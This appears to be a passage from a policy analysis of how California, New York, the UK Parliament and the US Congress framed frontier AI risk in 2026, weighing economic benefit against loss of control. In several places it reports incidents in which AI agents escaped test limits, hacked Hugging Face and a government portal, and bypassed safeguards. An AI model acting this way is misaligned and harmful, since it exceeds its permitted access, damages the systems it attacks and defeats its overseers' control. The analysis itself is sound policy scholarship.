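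Identifiable victims help to explain the White House's choices, since children, pensioners and musicians can all testify. But victims are not enough to get a bill passed. In March 2026, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* listed a bipartisan bill against AI scams as only introduced. Victims are not necessary either, because California and New York legislated on loss of control before it was known to have killed anyone. Laboratory tests provided some of the evidence that usually comes from victims. Even so, SB 53's reporting rules mostly require a death or an injury before an incident must be reported.

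Whether a regulator is already responsible for a risk affects the form of a law. SB 1047 would have created a new board. SB 53 sent incident reports to the state's emergency office, and New York put its new office inside its financial regulator. Neither agency had been responsible for frontier AI, so legislators can choose to assign a new risk to an existing body. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill also relies on an existing department, but it has not advanced.

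Bipartisan support alone predicts little. In the 118th Congress, 54 of the 150 bills had sponsors from both parties, and none became law. An earlier version of SB 53 passed the California Senate 37–0, but that margin may reflect how little the bill required of companies.

Low cost to industry is the explanation that best fits these cases. In both California and New York, the governor accepted the subject and the legislature then weakened the duties but kept much of the definition of the risk. SB 53 also had a solution ready, because the largest developers had already written safety frameworks voluntarily. Schiff had suggested that ethical concerns stalled in federal policy because they lacked a ready solution and because agencies fell back on their usual instruments. Requiring a company to publish a document is both feasible and familiar. However, two states and one federal bill are a small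 sample, and Illinois's audits show that cost is not always decisive.

Cost and benefit framing are hard to separate, because a company's compliance costs become a public concern once someone argues that the public will lose medicines or jobs as a result. Newsom's clause about innovation and the public good made that connection, as the "innovation killer" campaign had for months. Benefit framing probably helped turn private objections into a reason that a governor could state publicly. But businesses' requests for smaller fines and fewer reports can explain the specific ways SB 53 was weakened without it. Private lobbying may have mattered more than either argument. One congressional interviewee told Carvão and colleagues that large technology companies control the agenda through the "subtle machinery of the Hill", which leaves few documents to code.

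The frame matters more in the White House's proposal to limit state law. Officials justified the proposal by citing the need for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and for American dominance. The states they wanted to restrain were the ones that had put loss of control into law. Congress could adopt the proposal without debating loss of control, and Schattschneider's point about issues without an arena would then apply almost exactly.

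Benefits can also become part of the legal test. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill text dated 22 July from the Office of Rep. Trahan, has a definition that depends on whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the "probability and magnitude" of both. Medicines regulators make a similar comparison. The bill's test would oblige someone to estimate the risk, but it would also favour developers who promise large benefits, since a company that predicts a cure for cancer could justify a larger chance of disaster than one that predicts modest productivity gains.

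## Incidents and the argument from trust: the UK Parliament in 2026

In November 2026 a committee of British MPs listed ten gaps in the country's protection against dangerous AI models, and its main reason for closing them was economic. The sponsor of California's SB 53 had argued that safety rules would not get in the way of success. The MPs went further, arguing that Britain could not get the full benefits of AI without such rules. In the spring the same committee had been studying what AI meant for business and jobs. An escape by AI agents in July and a researcher's resignation in September help explain why it turned to safety.

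### Focusing events

Kingdon counted focusing events among the things that draw officials' attention to a problem. The American political scientist Thomas Birkland defined the term more strictly in *After Disaster* (1997), a study of hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He described a potential focusing event as sudden and fairly rare. It harms a particular place or community, or reveals that greater harm to it is possible, and policymakers and the public learn about the event at practically the same time.

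People who run a policy area usually hear about its problems first and can choose how to describe them. They lose that advantage when a tanker runs aground, because the public sees the oil at the same time they do. An industry that has called its safeguards adequate must then explain the pictures, and groups that have been losing the argument for years gain an audience for their account of what went wrong and their list of remedies. The US Congress had failed for more than a decade to agree on a comprehensive oil spill law when the *Exxon Valdez* hit a reef in Alaska in 1989. It passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year.

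Defenders of the old frame try to limit the political effect of such an event, for instance by blaming one careless captain. Much of the effect depends on which groups are already organised. Oil spills mobilised environmental groups, but few organised groups campaigned to prevent hurricane damage, so Congress talked mainly about relief.

Explaining attention by a "focusing event" can also be circular, because people tend to use the term only after attention has risen. Birkland guards against this by referring to "potential" focusing events, which lets researchers include disasters that legislators ignored.

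### From the AI race to human control

On 14 April 2026 the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee took evidence for an inquiry into AI, business and the workforce. The chair described the frontier AI race as a global competition "to build and control the most advanced AI systems", then turned to investment, growth zones and support for AI companies. "Control" here meant which countries and firms would own the technology, much as it had when Senator Hawley used the word in 2023. In a transcript of another session published by the UK Parliament, a witness called AI underused in bidding for public contracts. David Spence of Innovate UK, the national innovation agency, said that adoption was accelerating but very uneven.

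Other parts of Parliament were already worried about AI before the July incident. In a House of Lords debate on 4 June, a peer argued that regulation was "not antithetical to growth" and complained that ministers had hesitated over AI safety (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The peer said that the Pope, the head of MI5 and the founders of Anthropic were among those calling for action. On 25 June the Treasury Committee's chair wrote to the National Cyber Security Centre about frontier models (*Correspondence from the Chair to the National Cyber Security Centre*, 2026).

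That month several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Her letter, published by the House of Commons as *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), asked four questions about the incident:

- what it meant for Britain's AI safety framework
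- which reporting requirements existed, and whether they were adequate
- what the government had discussed with developers about keeping systems contained
- whether voluntary commitments were still enough

Onwurah mentioned no British victims and no benefits of AI. The incident mattered to her because of what it implied about other systems and about British rules. Four other questions, half the total, concerned the chair of a public research funder who had taken a lobbying job at Anthropic.

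Soon afterwards an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and warned that the race to build self-improving models might end in human extinction. Koopman (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning*, reported on 16 September that Parliament had invited Coxon to give evidence. On the same day Liam Byrne, the chair of the business committee, wrote to Narayan about regulation. Narayan (2026) replied, welcoming the committee's plan for a hearing on "trust and AI security", so the committee had linked trust with security two months before it published its report.

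On 22 September the committee released its letters to four companies, in *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026). It placed the session within its work on the UK's "economic strategy for AI", but some of its suggested questions directly addressed the concern that people could lose control of AI agents. One was whether firms would accept mandatory reporting of deceptive behaviour, "unauthorised replication and evidence that human control may be failing". Another was whether independent testing before release should be a legal duty.

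### The hearing of 13 October

The committee planned three panels of about an hour each (*AI adoption, safety and governance*, 2026). The first included critics of the companies, among them Daniel Kokotajlo and Steven Adler, both formerly of OpenAI. Policy executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta came next and had to respond to those critics. The director of the AI Security Institute and two senior civil servants followed.

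Kokotajlo told MPs that the industry's tolerance for risk was "catastrophically high" (Koopman, 2026, *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*). He said he had felt pressure at OpenAI to soften his public statements, and that the company had blocked publication of some internal research and forecasts. Adler described resistance at OpenAI to calling the technology dangerous, and said the reality "does not depend on whether you call it dangerous". He accepted that the culture might have changed since he left in 2024.

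If their accounts are right, some framing happens before an inquiry begins. A forecast that a company never publishes can't appear in anyone's submission, and officials who summarise the submissions will have no reason to notice that it is missing. This would be an example of what Bachrach and Baratz called nondecision-making, though it happened inside a company and the witnesses were describing a former employer.

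The next day the committee opened a long-term inquiry, announced in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Byrne said that officials had admitted the government "has still not decided how or when it will act". The committee will issue separate calls for written evidence on particular questions instead of a single call at the start. Members can therefore take up new dangers as they appear, which makes the opening terms less likely to exclude a risk.

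A government reorganisation may also explain some of the committee's new interest. Over the summer, Andy Burnham became prime minister and the committee's remit expanded from business and trade to include innovation and science. A committee with a wider remit will hear about more risks. But the reorganisation cannot be the whole explanation, because Onwurah's committee already dealt with AI and also took up the July incident.

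### The reasoning of *Guardrails for growth*

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee agreed its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), on 10 November and published it on 18 November. The report begins with what Britain could gain from AI. It cites OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. Using the top of that range, the committee calculates that AI could add as much as £38 billion a year to output and make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. The same calculation using the bottom of the range gives about £12 billion a year and £120 billion after ten years.

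The committee argues that Britain must spread AI through its economy and society to get the benefits. It says this "will not happen if AI is not trusted", and that recent incidents have damaged trust. It mentions agents that broke out of test environments, got into government systems and bypassed safeguards. The reference to government systems probably includes OpenAI's breach of the Australian health portal. On this argument, trust and the economic gain both depend on managing the risks of increasingly capable systems, and the MPs judged that "we are not there yet".

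They identified ten gaps in the British framework:

1. no definitions of acceptable harm or thresholds for risk
2. no legal power to demand access to models
3. no independent verification of companies' safety claims
4. too little control over training, containment and the internal use of models before release
5. no requirement for evidence of safety before release
6. no mandatory reporting of incidents
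7. no power to restrict or halt deployment
8. too few safeguards for releases that cannot be reversed
9. inadequate liability and redress
10. too little protection for whistleblowers

Loss of control is most visible in the gap on training and containment, where rules would apply before a model has customers. Use-based regulation misses that period. Officials would learn through incident reporting when containment had failed. A power to halt deployment is also useful, but it differs from the shutdown duty that the small research group wants, because an official could order a company to stop an agent that the company is unable to stop.

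The committee discusses misuse mainly in connection with open-weight models, which developers cannot recall once released. It also quotes MI5's director general on hostile interest in using AI for biological weapons, and suggests criminalising the use of models to cause harm.

The report has a benefit frame under Entman's definition, because the problem it addresses is that Britain might miss the gains from AI, and it identifies distrust as the cause. A researcher who measured attention by counting words or pages would class it as overwhelmingly about risk, because the passage headed "The prize" is one numbered paragraph, while the chapter on the ten gaps runs to about 14 pages.

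### Weak links in the argument

Some of AI's benefits do not need wide adoption. A few laboratories could discover a drug with AI even if most of the public distrusted the technology. The MPs also hope to export AI assurance services, which test and certify AI systems, and this trade would grow *because* customers are worried. The British think tank SMF made a similar case in *Assuring growth* (2024), forecasting a global market of $276 billion for assurance technologies by 2030. Testing firms thus have a commercial reason to talk about AI's dangers, at least the ones they can be paid to check.

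The claim that adoption needs trust is empirical, but the committee gives no source beside its statement that trust is necessary for the full benefits, though it cites the OECD for its productivity figures. Spence's evidence from the earlier inquiry pointed to differences between sectors and sizes of firm, which could reflect cost or skills as much as distrust. People also use systems they distrust when an employer requires it. Researchers could test the claim by comparing adoption before and after a well-publicised incident, in sectors that were more and less exposed to it.

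Trust can also rise even if risk does not fall, for instance through the literacy and showcase projects in Canada's strategy. The committee's own proposal for mandatory incident reporting might lower trust for a while, because the public would hear about more failures. A minister who cared only about adoption would therefore have a reason to prefer fewer reports.

Some risks have little or no effect on public trust. Trust may even grow as people gradually come to depend on AI, as with the tired doctors who defer to an X-ray model and miss a tumour, and their hospital has no adoption problem. The argument from trust also gives little weight to people who never choose whether to use a system, such as prisoners profiled by software, because their distrust will not slow adoption if the prison service is satisfied. And the public may not learn of a danger inside a company until it is too late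 to act on it.

The ten gaps cover more than the argument from trust requires. Weak controls on internal deployment would hardly have worried the public before July, because few people outside the companies knew about such tests. The incident made the risk public, so it could damage trust, and the committee could then include it in a case for growth.

### What this means for displacement

The two inquiries by Byrne's committee can be compared fairly closely. The Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), the transcript of the earlier inquiry's final panel on 8 July, lists seven members present. Six of them, including the chair, were still on the committee when it published its report in November. Their enthusiasm for AI's economic potential hardly changed, but this benefit framing did not prevent them from moving from questions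 about the workforce to a list of missing powers over dangerous models.

The argument from trust did not produce the list by itself either. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had used much the same argument in its 2024 report, *Governance of AI*. It wrote that AI could deliver on its promise if the public's trust "can be secured", but it endorsed the government's sector-by-sector approach. The remedies in 2026 were very different. By then there were incidents to explain, and a government institute had three years' experience of testing models.

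This is carriage, since a benefit argument brought risks onto the agenda, and it brought more of them than the hypothesis would predict. Unlike a hospital association, the MPs had no commercial interest in a narrower list of risks. They asked about human control in September, before the report made its growth argument, so the concern probably came first and the growth argument made it suitable for a business committee and a government that wanted investment.

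Displacement may still have occurred earlier. In the spring the committee had the same chair and the same interest in growth, and it opened its questioning with the AI race. That sequence matches Jones and Baumgartner's account of sudden jumps in attention. We don't know what would have happened without the July incident, though the calls for action in the Lords suggest that some committee would eventually have taken up the subject.

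### The human rights committee's choice

Ten days after Onwurah's letter, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, published a report on different risks. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) concentrates on discrimination, privacy and the right to a remedy. The committee had heard about sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, prisoner profiling that disproportionately affects ethnic minorities, software that flags workers for discipline without good reason, and face recognition in public places. In the report's contents list, the section on key risks has headings for those three rights and a fourth for "Other rights".

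The committee's timing and remit explain much of the difference. It began its inquiry in July 2025, received more than 70 written submissions and held ten oral evidence sessions. It finished taking evidence before many of the year's most prominent incidents, and it acknowledged "many high-profile developments" since. Its remit is human rights, so discrimination is an obvious subject for it. Both committees could claim AI safety as their subject partly because the term is so broad. Rough's *AI safety* (2026), a Commons Library briefing for MPs, notes that the government has taken the term to mean preventing and reducing harms from AI, whether accidental or deliberate.

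The human rights committee wanted an AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 recommendations, including due diligence duties on AI developers and the organisations that deploy their systems. Both committees thus found serious gaps in existing law.

The human rights committee wrote that its proposals need not "compromise the use of AI" for growth where that use is safe, and quoted a witness who said that the only growth worth having "protects human rights". The committee treats rights as a limit on how a country may pursue growth, whereas the business committee treats managing risk as a means to growth. If researchers found that people adopt AI whether or not they trust it, the business committee would lose its main argument, but the case for protecting a prisoner from biased profiling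 would be unaffected.

The human rights committee also complained that the government had focused on growth, but it credited ministers with steps against some risks, "especially around national security". In its view, the emphasis on benefits had drawn attention away more from the rights of ordinary people than from the security dangers that worried Kokotajlo, which is close to the opposite of the displacement hypothesis.

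### Burnham's line in the sand

On 30 November Prime Minister Burnham answered questions from the Liaison Committee, mostly made up of the chairs of Commons select committees. Byrne asked how he would deal with AI-enabled attacks and with systems that advance faster than people can keep them safe. In the transcript Byrne (2026) posted in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Burnham reads from a letter the AI Security Institute (2026) had sent him the day before. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". It also found that current safety methods had "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

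Burnham proposed an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20. It would be based on four principles: people must stay in control of AI, developers must be open about risks and incidents, independent experts must be able to check their work, and AI must be a force for good. He told the committee that he did not want to alarm anybody, and mentioned health research and productivity.

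Burnham's principles follow a different order from *Guardrails for growth*, with human control first and no economic justification attached to it. The official announcement, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), places misuse within the fourth principle, under which the public can be confident that AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of "bad actors". Burnham therefore still presented misuse in terms of benefits and public confidence, but he treated loss of control as a danger in its own right.

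The measures that followed were uneven. Burnham said that the speed of a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions suggested the attackers had used AI tools, and that more AI-assisted attacks had been reported in November than in the previous six months combined. He ordered an urgent investigation and a review of every department's cyber defences, and promised to pass a cyber security bill. A new Cabinet committee will oversee AI, and the Budget added £500 million for testing frontier models, cyber defence and the protection of public services.

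The announcement included no bill on frontier AI. An attack on a British ministry led to domestic action within days, while loss of control led to a plan for international talks and an offer of testing to companies and other governments. Byrne welcomed the principles but asked whether the companies would go along with them, since Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about its safety work. Burnham replied that people in the laboratories had themselves been saying that governments needed to intervene.

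### The US Congress in autumn 2026

American legislators responded to the same two events with much less talk of benefits. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, reports that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill in September, mainly because of Coxon's resignation. Hawley sent Sam Altman 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack and other cases of "AI models going rogue". Bernie Sanders planned both a bill to ban the development of superintelligence and a closed briefing for lawmakers with Geoffrey Hinton.

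Klobuchar and Hawley both heard Bengio and Russell warn about loss of control in July 2023, but asked about other subjects. Nobody could tell them about an actual escape then, so the change fits Birkland's account better than any explanation based on new arguments.

Hawley's questions led to a hearing on 30 September in a subcommittee responsible for disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) said that about a thousand agents had taken part in the attack, and that companies which automated their research would have groups of agents hundreds of times larger. Five days later, former insiders gave similar warnings to New York City's council. Gioino (2026) reports in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google couldn't tell the councillors how big the risk was. The same four companies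 appeared before MPs in London the following week.

The same witnesses and companies moved between legislatures, so these cases were not independent. They still show that concerns about loss of control could reach lawmakers without an argument about trust or growth.

OpenAI had also changed its message since Altman argued against mandatory approval in May 2025. In September 2026 it urged congressional offices by email to pass "foundational AI safety legislation", and one of its executives wrote in support of mandatory national requirements. The two positions are compatible, because such requirements need not include approval. Companies that want one federal standard have their own reasons to ask for a law, and OpenAI had another reason after an incident for which it was responsible.

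LaCasse thought that passing a safety bill before the November elections might be a remote possibility. House Democrats were preparing to create a select committee on AI with subpoena power if they won the chamber, which they did. Bill Foster and Ted Lieu led the effort, and Lieu has also called for a federal "kill switch" requirement. Such a committee could take up loss of control without first presenting it as a problem for schools, energy or trade. LaCasse sees other Democrats as the main obstacle, because they already oversee AI from their own committees and may not want to share that oversight.
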